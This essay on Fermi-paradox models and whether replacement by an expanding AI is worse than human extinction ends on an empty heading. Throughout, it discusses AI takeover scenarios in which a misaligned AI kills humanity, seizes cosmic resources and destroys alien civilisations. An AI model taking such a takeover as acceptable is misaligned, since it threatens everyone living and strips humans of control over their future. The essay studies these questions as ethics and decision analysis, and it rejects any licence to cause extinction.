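In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) think the paradox comes largely from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In their example, multiplying nine unknown factors gives the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy would be almost impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

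Sandberg and colleagues then do the same with the real Drake equation. The most uncertain factor is how often life begins. It may require a rare arrangement of molecules, and nobody knows how rare to within a hundred orders of magnitude. They set the middle of their range at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, but allow for far lower rates. The mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52%, and in the observable universe at 38%.

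These figures don't yet account for the silence. A failed search of a thousand nearby stars hardly changes them, raising the first to 53% and the second to 39%. If we assume that civilisations would settle the galaxy, the fact that nobody seems to have done so is much stronger evidence, and raises them to 99.6% and 85%. This evidence mainly lowers the estimate of how often life begins and hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, so Sandberg and colleagues see little reason in the silence to be pessimistic about our own survival.

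Drawing every factor from published estimates, instead of assuming an enormous range for one that nobody can measure, still gives a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. A more important limitation than this uncertainty is that the Drake equation counts the civilisations that exist at one time. We could be alone today and still have successors from elsewhere in three billion years.

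### Are we unusually early?

Hanson and colleagues point out that about 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer. If their planets stay habitable, life there has far more time to complete the hard steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should then appear long after us. They calculate that more than 99% of advanced life arises later than today, unless both there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

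They explain our earliness by proposing that expanding civilisations, which they call "grabby", will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space in which new ones can arise. We are early compared with all the civilisations that could have arisen if the universe had stayed empty, but not compared with those that can arise before this deadline.

The model has three unknowns:

- **How strongly the chance of a civilisation rises with time.** They estimate this from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, using six as a middle value and 3–12 as a plausible range.
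- **How often expanding civilisations appear.** They treat our own date as a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin. They think the date is informative even if we never expand.
- **How fast they expand.** Slow expanders would leave large, visible patches in the sky. If they travel at close to the speed of light, there is little time between seeing them and being overrun, so it is less surprising that we see nothing.

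On these estimates, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we or our descendants could meet such a civilisation 200 million to 2 billion years from now. If we died out, another civilisation would probably take our place on a similar timescale.

The argument fails if we aren't early, and we may not be, because planets around small, long-lived stars may be poor homes for life. Many of them always have the same side facing the star and are exposed to violent flares. Hanson and colleagues answer that life might take a different path there, for example on planets covered by oceans, where most of these problems matter less.

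Cook's more technical objection is that they compare us with two different groups. When they count the hard steps, they treat us as typical of civilisations on planets that last about as long as the Earth. When they argue that we are early, they compare us with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If we use only the first group, we are not especially early, since star formation is declining and there will be few such planets in the distant future. If we use only the second, the date we appeared is evidence that there were few hard steps or that long-lived planets are rarely habitable, and either would make us less early. Cook therefore thinks they can't assume both many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, which their argument requires.

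### One civilisation or a thousand

This objection stems from a disagreement about what we can learn from the fact that we exist. Suppose two worlds are equally likely before we consider our own existence. One contains a single civilisation, and the other contains a thousand, all much like ours.

According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should favour worlds that contain more observers like us. The second world contains a thousand times as many, so under SIA we should favour it by 1,000 to 1. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. In both worlds a random observer would belong to a civilisation like ours, so the two worlds remain equally likely under SSA.

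Now suppose that 999 of the thousand civilisations live around red dwarfs, and only one lives around a star like the Sun. Under SSA, somebody drawn at random from the first world is certain to be in our situation, but the chance is only 1 in 1,000 in the second world, so SSA now favours the first world by 1,000 to 1. SIA leaves the two equal, because each contains exactly one civilisation in our situation.

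Both rules have problems. Nick Bostrom imagines physicists about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA can tell them the experiment is unnecessary, since the larger universe is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this presumptuous. SSA avoids that result, but it requires us to choose which observers to include in the draw, and nobody has found a principled way to choose. The draw might include all conscious beings, all members of technological civilisations, or only people who know what we know.

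Finnveden prefers a third approach, anthropic decision theory, which changes what we should do but not what we should believe. If the universe is large enough, it contains many copies of us, who face the same choice and decide the same way. In a world with a thousand times as many copies, our decision has a thousand times the effect. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare should therefore act as if SIA were true, even if they don't believe it.

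### What follows under SIA

Finnveden starts with a range of estimates similar to that of Sandberg and colleagues, but sets its middle much lower, at one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. He then calculates that about 17 quadrillion Earth-like planets were close enough and old enough for a civilisation from one of them to have reached us by now. Since apparently none did, expanding civilisations are probably not much more common than one per 17 quadrillion such planets.

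SIA pushes in the other direction, towards worlds where life is common. Together, the two pressures leave a narrow range, with a median of about one expanding civilisation per 26 quadrillion planets. A more pessimistic starting estimate hardly changes this result, as long as it doesn't rule the range out.

Finnveden then simulates how such civilisations would spread, assuming that whoever arrives first keeps the territory. On average, others take 95% of the space within our reach before we get there. If we never came, they would eventually reach 64% of the remaining 5% in his detailed calculation, though his summary gives around 70%. This share ranges from about half to four-fifths when he varies the speed of the probes and the timing of planet formation. In the main case, our extinction would leave a little under 2% of the space within our reach empty.

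*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about SIA with a simpler model. The model predicts that if expanding civilisations travel at speed *v* and light at speed *c*, the probability that at least one is already visible somewhere in our sky is 1 − *v*³/*c*³. That is 88% if they travel at half the speed of light and 49% if they travel at 80% of it. Astronomers have looked at about 100,000 galaxies without finding one whose inhabitants use more than 85% of its starlight, but most of the civilisations in Olson's model would be much further away. Even if a search of the whole sky found nothing, his formulas imply that we should lower our estimate of how often such civilisations arise by only a factor of eight if they travel at half the speed of light, and a factor of about two if they travel at 80% of it.

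A more serious problem is that SIA may instead support the conclusion that civilisations arise very often but almost never leave home. Such a universe would contain the most civilisations like ours, because few would expand and prevent others from arising. Katja Grace pointed out that SIA therefore predicts that we will never leave either. The other civilisations would exist, but they would not come here. Finnveden sets this possibility aside by assuming that at least one civilisation in 10,000 expands, because our choices would make little difference to the distant future if expansion were practically impossible. That may be a good reason to ignore the possibility when making plans, but it isn't evidence against it, so his 95% depends on that assumption and is not the overall probability that somebody will come.

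### What follows under SSA

Cook's model allows a direct comparison of the rules. It has eight unknowns, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, the share of civilisations that expand and how fast they travel. Cook starts with three sets of assumptions about how common civilisations are, ranging from optimistic to pessimistic, and updates each on the same facts: we appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old with about a billion years left, and we see no expanding civilisation.

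The table shows how likely it is, after this update, that we are alone in the observable universe. For anthropic decision theory, the percentages are the weight to give that possibility when making decisions.

| Approach | Optimistic start | Middle start | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Decision theory, total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, observers in civilisations that haven't expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
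| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Decision theory, average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

With the middle starting assumptions and the first version of SSA, Cook is therefore about 85% confident that no expanding civilisation lies in our future light cone, the region of space and time that we could ever affect. Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the same version of SSA but expect us to meet one. Cook and Hanson's group differ because they treat long-lived planets differently. SSA favours worlds where our situation is typical. Hanson and colleagues explain how it could be typical with a deadline for civilisations to appear. It would also be typical if planets around small stars were uninhabitable, which Cook's starting assumptions make fairly likely.

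The 85% depends on those assumptions. When Cook starts from a flatter set of assumptions and assumes that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone falls to 59%. It falls to 40% if we also allow that expanding civilisations may be in our sky but too hard to recognise. Evidence about whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable would therefore matter a great deal under SSA, but hardly at all under SIA.

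A review of these models posted online in 2025 did not settle which of the rules to use. The reviewer considered Finnveden's starting estimate the most pessimistic, because Finnveden assumes that life begins very rarely, and took Cook's middle case as the best guess. According to the review, Cook's model implies that other civilisations could reach about 84% of the resources within our reach, if we use anthropic decision theory and care about total welfare.

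Someone who gave SIA and Cook's 85% version of SSA equal weight would put the chance of an expanding civilisation in our future at about 57%. That figure mostly reflects an unresolved disagreement about which rule of probability to use. Better telescopes could change the figure but would not settle the disagreement.

### What if others are hiding?

All four models rely in some way on the silence, which may be misleading. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that life that could make itself known across space may have evolved in many places, but that species that advertise themselves tend to be wiped out. Others may keep quiet for fear of this. The universe could then hold many more civilisations than the models allow, and some might be close enough to occupy the solar system soon after we had gone.

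They might also stay where they are, since settling a new system would risk drawing attention. For Kent's idea to explain why nobody has settled our galaxy, caution or danger would have to stop almost every civilisation from expanding conspicuously. In that case we would have many neighbours, but they might never settle most of the space we left empty.

The civilisations that came might not be biological. Cook counts an AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded as an expanding civilisation, so the models' estimates of how many will come don't depend on whether AIs or their makers are in charge.

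## Would extinction leave room for others that replacement takes away?

In an otherwise empty universe, replacement by AI is better than total extinction if the successors' future is worth more than nothing. If other civilisations would eventually settle the space we left behind, replacement is better only if the successors' future is worth more than what those civilisations would have done with the same space.

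Evira, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, made this point in *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*. The post compares disasters caused by AI with disasters caused by biotechnology or nanotechnology, but the reasoning also applies to replacement and total extinction:

1. If humanity died out and left no successor, other civilisations would eventually use at least part of the space our descendants would have used.
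2. What they did with it would have value.
3. An AI that replaced us and expanded would keep the space for itself.
4. The AI's use of the space would be worth less than theirs.
5. Replacement by such an AI would therefore be worse than total extinction.

Evira imagines one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies, each able to reach its own hundred and those of its neighbours. If a pandemic killed us, a neighbour could settle our hundred galaxies and do something worthwhile with them. Evira thinks we value things like fun and learning because they helped our ancestors survive, and that evolution may have given aliens similar values for the same reason. But an AI that could take over the Earth could probably take over our hundred galaxies too, and Evira expects it to turn them into something like paperclips.

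### How good would the AI have to be?

Let a good future run by our descendants be worth 1, and consider only the space those descendants would have used. Let *r* be the share of it that others would take up if we left no successor. Let *a* be the value of the whole space if others used all of it, and *m* its value if the AI did. Total extinction is then worth *r* × *a* and replacement is worth *m*, so total extinction is better when

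*m* < *r* × *a*

A commenter on Evira's post applies Lukas Finnveden's estimate that others would eventually take about 70% of the space we would otherwise have reached first. If the good human future is worth 1, aliens would use the space as well as we would (*a* = 1), and the AI's future is worth no more than empty space (*m* = 0), then total extinction loses 0.3 and replacement loses 1. The commenter concludes that preventing the AI takeover is about three times as valuable as preventing extinction. They add that the ratio would be lower if we valued aliens less than humans or thought the AI's future somewhat good, and higher if we thought the AI's future bad.

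The table shows how much the AI's future would have to be worth for replacement to be as good as total extinction.

| Share others would take (*r*) | Others as good as us (*a* = 1) | Half as good (*a* = 0.5) | A tenth as good (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Any AI future with positive value is better than total extinction if nobody else would ever come. But if others would otherwise take most of the space and use it well, even a fairly good AI future is worse than extinction.

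This can reverse the ranking for people who think an AI civilisation would have some value. If *m* is 0.25, as Paul Christiano guessed, and aliens are as good as us, replacement is better than total extinction only if *r* is below 0.25. The estimates from the forum participant who put AIs at 10–30% of the value of human control and aliens at 50–90% give a similar result. At the midpoints, *m* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.7, so replacement is better only if others would take less than about 29% of the space.

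### A lonely world and a crowded one

We don't know whether anyone else is out there, and averaging *r* over the possibilities gives too much weight to crowded worlds, where our descendants would have had less space to begin with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two worlds are equally likely. In the lonely world, our descendants would settle 100 galaxies, all of which stay empty if we die out. In the crowded world, others have already taken most of the space, so our descendants would settle only 5 galaxies. If we died out, others would take 3.5 of those. Across the two worlds, others would take 3.5 of the 105 galaxies at stake, or about 3%, even though the average of their shares in each world (0% and 70%) is 35%. With *a* = 1, an AI future worth 0.04 would be better than total extinction.

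Now suppose the crowded world contains a thousand civilisations exactly like ours, all facing the same choice and deciding it the same way. If we count all of them, 5,000 galaxies are at stake in the crowded world, and others would take up 3,500 of them. Adding the lonely world's 100 galaxies brings the total at stake to 5,100, of which others would take up 69%.

The results of the most detailed work on this question depend heavily on whether we count the choices of our exact copies. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a series of nine online posts, Riché (2025) examines the claim that it makes little difference to the value of the universe whether a civilisation from Earth ever spreads through space. In the fifth post, *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, he estimates *r* at 84%, or 64% on more conservative assumptions about how common civilisations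 are. Both figures assume a form of evidential decision theory, under which we consider everything our choice is evidence for, including what those copies will choose. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what our choice causes, he puts *r* at no more than 50% with his preferred estimate of how common civilisations are, and no more than 1% with the conservative one.

People who accept SIA can reach a high figure without the copies, because they already think the crowded world is far more likely than the lonely one. For people who reject SIA, the 84% is a weight for making decisions, and they may still expect the space around us to stay empty.

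The copies may also not exist. Riché notes that exact copies should exist if the universe is infinite, but not if it is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously. He thinks weaker resemblances between civilisations might be enough to link their decisions, which would push *r* even higher, but he gives no figure.

The 84% is less precise than it looks. Tristan Cook's model gave the underlying results only as a graph, and Riché got the 84% by measuring areas on it. He had earlier estimated it by eye at about 82%.

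He also considers how much the space would still be worth when others arrived, since they might come as much as 40 billion years after our descendants would have. Many stars would have burned out by then. He thinks the most useful resources are as likely to be stars as things that run down slowly or not at all, such as dark energy and free gas. On average, he estimates a loss of about 6% of the value, which lowers the estimate from 84% to 79%. He calls these guesses speculative.

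### Would others use the space well?

Riché also argues that other civilisations would produce about as much value as ours from the same resources. He guesses 95–99% as much, though he sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure is below 25% or above 200%.

His main reason is that we know little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does billions of years later. Unless we find something unusual about humanity that would still matter by then, he thinks we should treat ourselves as typical. He also expects competition to narrow the range of civilisations that spread. Life based on carbon and water may start sooner and more often than other kinds, a few kinds of planet may suit it best, and one species may dominate each planet. Countries and companies then compete to develop the technology first. Evolution may also favour cooperation in many species, since helping relatives and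 returning favours are advantageous almost anywhere. He admits that his post on this subject leaves out the opposing arguments.

Not knowing how two futures differ can be a reason to give them the same expected value, but only if we have no evidence that favours one of them. An astrobiologist who commented on the series pointed out that we know humans are conscious, whereas aliens might behave in complicated ways without feeling anything. He or she would want to meet and test them before relying on them to replace us. Another commenter replied that uncertainty about aliens doesn't entitle us to leave them out of the calculation. Leaving them out means setting *r* × *a* to zero, which is also a guess.

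Even if aliens would use the space less well than our descendants, they might use it better than the AI that replaced us. Nate Soares expects they would, and in the essay where he grades futures from strong utopia to strong dystopia, he argues that evolution shaped aliens much as it shaped us, so their goals are more likely to overlap with ours. Developers train an AI to do well at chosen tasks, which he expects to produce goals much less like ours. He thinks it about 90% likely that if we built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He is less pessimistic about aliens, giving odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced species are sentient rather than few. He calls these numbers rough and off the cuff.

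Soares guesses that a future run by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty universe. But he also guesses that it would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by humans who never built superintelligence, and he thinks friendly superintelligence would make the human future better still. If *a* were 0.01, *r* were 0.7 and the AI's future were worth nothing, total extinction would lose 0.993 and replacement would lose 1. The loss from replacement would then be less than 1% larger, instead of three times as large. So we can accept Soares's ranking of aliens above AI and still find little comfort in leaving the universe to aliens. Soares says that we shouldn't destroy ourselves and hope that aliens settle the space instead.

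His ranking depends on AI being stranger than aliens. An AI trained on human writing might be more like us than aliens are, as one participant in the earlier dispute about alien and AI values insisted. Soares also points out that shared values make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. An alien that cared about pain might inflict it on purpose, while an AI that only wanted paperclips would not have that motive.

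Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents are unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. This applies to aliens as much as to our descendants, so it suggests that *a* is positive. But it also suggests that an AI's aims needn't be terrible, since an AI could aim for something we are neutral about, such as paperclips. The argument therefore gives us no reason to prefer aliens to AI.

If someone expects an alien civilisation to contain more suffering than happiness, *a* is negative and the argument reverses. If *a* is −0.5 and *r* is 0.7, total extinction is worth −0.35. An AI that felt nothing, created no one who could suffer and kept the aliens out would be worth zero, which is better. People who want to minimise suffering, as Brian Tomasik does, could therefore prefer an unconscious AI to an extinction that left space for aliens to fill.

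One of Evira's readers thought the argument might survive even if aliens had very different values from ours. If agents throughout a large universe reason alike, our leaving space to strangers makes it more likely that distant strangers leave space to civilisations whose values we share. But this only gives us a reason to leave the space, and does not make what the aliens do with it any better.

### Aliens may lose their planets to AI too

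If superintelligent AI is so dangerous that it replaces us, it may also replace many of the civilisations that would have used our space. Suppose a fraction *q* of the space taken up by others would go to AIs that had replaced their makers, and that these AIs are about as good as ours. If *h* is the value of a future run by the others, then

*a* = (1 − *q*) × *h* + *q* × *m*

If we put this into the condition *m* < *r* × *a* and solve for *m*, total extinction is better when

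*m* < *r* × (1 − *q*) × *h* / (1 − *r* × *q*)

With *r* = 0.7 and *h* = 1, the threshold for *m* falls as follows:

| Share of others replaced by their own AI (*q*) | Value the AI's future needs for replacement to match extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| One third | 0.61 |
| Half | 0.54 |
| Nine tenths | 0.19 |
| All | 0 |

The threshold falls slowly at first because a good AI future also raises the value of what others would do with the space. If half the others have lost control to AIs like ours, the AI's future still has to be worth at least 0.54.

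If AI replaced every other expanding civilisation, total extinction here would leave 70% of the space to their AIs and the other 30% empty. Replacement would then be better than extinction if such AIs were good on balance, and worse if they were bad.

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. This is not quite the same as *q*, because some of those AIs might break down or stay at home and take none of our space. But if AIs expanded faster than living creatures, they could end up with more than a third of it.

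The assumption that alien AIs would be as good as ours could also be wrong. If our AI learned something from human writing that made its future better by our standards, an alien AI would probably lack it. That would make replacement by our own AI look better compared with extinction, which would leave some of the space to alien AIs.

### Riché's comparison of four aims

In his last post, Riché multiplies the share of space that others would take, 0.84, by the value they would produce, 0.90, which he calls a slightly conservative speculative guess. He rounds the result to 0.75. By this measure, if no civilisation from Earth ever spread, we would lose only a quarter of the value that one would have created on average.

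He then compares four things people might try to achieve. In his optimistic case, humanity has a 50% chance of building an aligned AI. If it succeeds, its civilisation is certain to spread. If it fails, the misaligned AI has a 50% chance of spreading. An aligned future is worth 1 and a misaligned one is worth 0. Something from Earth therefore has a 75% chance of spreading, and if it does, a two-thirds chance of being aligned. This makes a civilisation from Earth that spreads worth 0.67 on average. Without it, the others would produce 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5.

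The table shows the value of raising each relevant probability by the same amount, first assuming others would produce nothing, then using his ratio of 0.75.

| Aim | Others produce nothing | Ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Make it more likely that a civilisation from Earth spreads at all, for example by preventing a pandemic | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Make it less likely that a misaligned AI spreads | 0 | 0.50 |
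| Make it more likely that whatever spreads is aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Make it more likely that something spreads and that it is aligned, with equal effort on each | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Keeping a misaligned AI from spreading has no value in the first column because the space would be just as worthless if it stayed empty. In the second column, it is worth 0.5 because others could use the space. This is the displacement argument again, with *r* × *a* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.

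These figures apply if every probability is equally easy to change. Riché also gives a version in which probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change. In that version, keeping a misaligned AI from spreading has 56% of the value of making whatever spreads more likely to be aligned.

His pessimistic case shows how much the argument depends on assuming that other civilisations resemble ours. In that case, humanity has only a 1% chance of building an aligned AI. He assumes the others are similar, so they nearly always fail too, and the value of leaving the space to them drops from 0.5 to about 0.015. The argument would be stronger for someone who thought humanity was unusually bad at alignment, and he notes that such a person might put the ratio above 1.

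He values a misaligned AI at zero, which he calls a middle-ground assumption. If such an AI were worth 0.25, as Christiano guessed, and nothing else changed, stopping its spread would gain 0.25 instead of 0.5. If it were worth more than 0.5, stopping its spread would make things worse.

### Does alien life make extinction less of a disaster?

In 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok imagined an astronomer who finds that the dark side of a nearby planet is lit by artificial light. He argued that if there is a civilisation so close to us, there are probably billions in our galaxy. Somebody who cares about the far future, as Derek Parfit did, and about other species, as Peter Singer does, should then worry much less about human extinction. The moral difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone would shrink, because aliens would provide the future that humanity had lost.

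He added that even finding single-celled life on a nearby planet would point in the same direction, because it would suggest that intelligent life is more common than we thought. Such discoveries would raise *r*, but only if some of that life goes on to build civilisations that spread.

Tabarrok concluded that we should become more willing to take large risks for large benefits, and gave AI and biotechnology as examples. This makes sense for a gamble that might end in total extinction. Suppose we can either have a safe future worth 0.6 or take a 50% chance of a future worth 1. If failure means total extinction and others would recover 0.7, the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85, so we should take it. But if failure means replacement by a worthless AI that expands, the gamble is worth only 0.5, less than the safe future. One of Tabarrok's readers made the underlying point that a misaligned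 superintelligence would threaten aliens too, because it wouldn't stop at the Earth.

Other readers doubted that aliens could fully make up for losing us. One suggested that even if intelligent species tend to have similar minds, our descendants might have kinds of experience that nobody else would have. If so, something would be lost when a civilisation disappeared from a crowded galaxy, even if others used all of its space. That loss would lower *a*, but it would give us a reason to prefer our AI to the aliens only if the AI carried on something distinctively human.

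### An AI that never spreads

The displacement argument applies only if the AI takes space that others would have used. A reader of Evira's post thought that many AI disasters would leave room for alien civilisations, and that we shouldn't be more than 90% confident about any feature of a world after such a disaster. Even an AI that expanded might meet or trade with a stronger civilisation. Soares expects advanced civilisations to trade when they meet, because war would waste resources and neither side would have an easy way to destroy the other. But trade would not return the galaxies the AI had already settled.

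Suppose there is a probability *e* that the AI expands and keeps everyone else out, and that otherwise it stays on Earth and makes no real difference to the rest of space. Replacement is then worth *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *r* × *a*, and total extinction is better by

*e* × (*r* × *a* − *m*)

If the AI might not expand, the threshold for *m* is the same as before, but the difference between the outcomes shrinks. With *r* = 0.7, *a* = 1 and *m* = 0, total extinction is better by 0.7 if the AI is certain to expand, but by only 0.07 if the chance of expansion is 10%. If the AI never expands, others can use distant galaxies in either case, and the comparison depends on what the AI does with the Earth.

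Riché gives some reasons why an AI might fail to spread even after killing everyone. For example, it could be able to destroy humanity before it could run mines and factories on its own, so it might not outlast us for long. If it then broke down, the outcome would be total extinction rather than replacement. Replacement leaves room for others only if the AI carries on a civilisation without expanding.

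Even an AI that never left the Earth could prevent another intelligent species from evolving here. In a crowded universe, this would make little difference, since others would settle our part of space anyway. But if the rest of the universe is lifeless, only a second species from Earth could use any of it. If such a species had a 10% chance of evolving and spreading, and would then use most of the space, *r* would be just under 0.1. An AI that covered the Earth with machines would reduce *r* to zero.

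### Aliens who are already there

So far, the aliens in the calculation have only lost space they might otherwise have used. An expanding AI might also reach planets where aliens already live. In Soares's parable about the puppet shows, the AI burns the young alien civilisations it finds. That would harm them far more than reaching an empty galaxy before them.

We should subtract from the value of replacement only the harm that total extinction would avoid. If the AI's own activities were worth 0.75 and total extinction were worth 0.7, replacement would be slightly better. If the AI also destroyed civilisations whose futures would have been worth 0.1, and those civilisations would otherwise have survived, replacement would fall to 0.65 and total extinction would be better. But if we left no successor, the aliens who came instead might destroy the same young civilisations. A human civilisation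 that spread carelessly could also destroy them.

The harm also matters on a simple person-affecting view, which doesn't count failing to create happy lives as a loss. On this view, total extinction and replacement are equally bad if nobody else exists. But aliens living on a distant planet when the AI arrives would have existed in either case, since nothing that happened on Earth could have affected them before then. If the AI would kill them, replacement is worse for them than total extinction, which gives people who hold this view a reason to prefer extinction.

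For the same reason, an expanding AI could harm others even if *r* is low. If *r* is low because life almost never begins, there is nobody to harm. But *r* could also be low because the universe is full of civilisations that stay at home, perhaps to avoid attracting attention, as Adrian Kent suggested. An AI from Earth might destroy a great many of these civilisations, even though they would leave our galaxies empty if we died out.

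## Does the ranking change what anyone ought to do?

A doctor may think it is better to die of a heart attack than after years of dementia, but this doesn't entitle her to give her patients heart attacks. Similarly, thinking that total extinction would be better than replacement by AI doesn't settle whether anyone may bring about either.

### Why neither ranking is a licence

Anyone who caused total extinction or replacement by force would kill more than 8 billion people. Each of those people has a right not to be killed, and murdering them would be equally wrong whatever followed, as in the case of the lodger who poisons the old man.

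If we ignore rights and compare only expected values, we can reach the alarming conclusion that we should end humanity. Suppose survival is worth 1, replacement 0, and total extinction 0.7 because other civilisations would use most of the space. Someone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 30% would then expect a better result from ending humanity now than from letting it continue. This is a good reason not to make such decisions by arithmetic alone. All the numbers are guesses, nobody could correct a mistake, and there are ways to make a takeover less likely without killing anyone. People who give priority to suffering can reach the same conclusion with other numbers, which is why critics accuse them of wanting to destroy the world.

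Some philosophers think rights give way when enough is at stake. They might allow a pilot to shoot down a hijacked airliner that is about to hit a full stadium. But the pilot knows what is about to happen and has no other way to stop it. Nobody knows that an AI will take over and spread, and stopping a dangerous AI project doesn't require killing everybody.

Either outcome could also come about peacefully, if people stopped having children. This would violate nobody's rights if everyone freely chose it. But a couple who decide not to have children can't decide for their neighbours, and a government that imposed childlessness would wrong billions of people. Derek Shiller's plan for a comfortable extinction is therefore permissible only if practically everyone agrees to it.

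### Does the case for delaying AI depend on the ranking?

The ranking could still affect which dangers we should work hardest to prevent, as in Riché's comparison of interventions, and how much risk we should accept. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that humans would use the universe much better than unaligned AIs, drew a conclusion about risk in 2025. He described what he considers the standard case for delaying advanced AI:

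1. An existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while a delay would only postpone that value slightly. Even a tiny reduction in the risk is therefore worth a delay.
2. Advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe, and a delay would give researchers time to make it safer.
3. We should therefore delay it, even if people alive today have to wait longer for better medicine.

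Barnett objects that the first step applies to an asteroid but not to AI. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that killed us could carry civilisation on. He compares this to one human generation dying and the next replacing it. He infers that people who make the standard case must care about the human species as such, rather than about total welfare. He accepts that human extinction would be terrible for those alive at the time. A utilitarian could, he grants, defend delay by arguing that the AIs would be unconscious or miserable, but he says he has seen few people argue for this in detail.

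On the total view, though, delay can be worthwhile even if the two futures differ only slightly in value. Let a good human future be worth 1 and an AI future *m*. If a delay makes a takeover less likely by one percentage point, it gains 0.01 × (1 − *m*). With Paul Christiano's guess of 0.25 for *m*, that is 0.75% of the value of the whole future. Suppose the future would last 10 billion years and a ten-year delay would lose ten of them, or a billionth. The delay is then worthwhile unless the AI future is worth at least 99.99999% as much as the human one. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made us safer. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) repeats this point in a note but otherwise counts only the interests of people alive today.

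Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgment until we have evidence. But having no idea which future is better is different from knowing that they are equally good. So much is at stake that even a slight reason to expect less from AIs, such as doubt about whether they would be conscious, outweighs the harm of waiting. A slight reason to expect more from them would make a takeover welcome. On the total view, the interests of people alive today could decide the matter only if the two futures were almost exactly equal in expected value.

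One of Barnett's critics thought there was reason to expect less, because we share genes and culture with the next generation of humans but not with AIs. Barnett replied, much as he had in 2024, that human training will shape the AIs. He also suspects that most people care little about the species. He imagines a choice between a hundred years of utopia, after which everyone dies painlessly and aliens settle the Earth, and two hellish years, after which everyone dies in pain and different humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the utopia, as he expects, but they would also live much longer and better lives in it, so their choice would show only that they don't value the species above everything else.

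### What delay would cost the living

Barnett thinks the interests of living people count against delaying AI, because AI might cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. He assumes that about 68 million people would die in each year of a pause, which comes to 680 million over ten years, or 8.3% of the world's population. He compares this with a 2% risk that AI kills everyone, a figure one of his critics had once offered as a safe lower bound, and supposes that the pause would halve that risk. The pause would then save 1% of the population in expectation, or about 80 million people.

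The critic agreed that a pause would be a mistake if it lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year and future people didn't count. But he expected it to lower the risk by considerably more. Barnett's figure also assumes that AI could have prevented every death during the pause. If AI could prevent only half of them, or if more limited AI tools kept improving medicine in the meantime, the pause would cause far fewer deaths.

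Bostrom makes a more detailed version of this argument. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Building it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

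(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true as long as *x* is below about 97%. When he allows for AI becoming safer over time, it is usually best to wait, if at all, for less than ten years. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

This calculation counts only the years that living people gain or lose, so the ranking of extinction and replacement is irrelevant to it. The result is the same whether the AI that kills them breaks down the next day or spreads through the galaxy.

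One critic pointed out that the same formula would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42. Most people would find that monstrous. This case differs from one where everyone faces an equal risk, because the victims suffer all of the harm and the survivors get all of the benefit. But in both cases, somebody imposes a terrible danger on people who may not have agreed to it.

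In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives as a bridge begins to rise. The driver could save five minutes by jumping the gap, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks our permission, and we would refuse.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent and leaves out much of what people care about, including future generations. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. This seems a reasonable minimum for a risk that everyone shares, though it would still expose a minority to a danger they had rejected. Majority consent would not be enough for a plan certain to kill everyone, because a majority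 can't give up other people's right to life.

### Would we need an AI to defend us from aliens?

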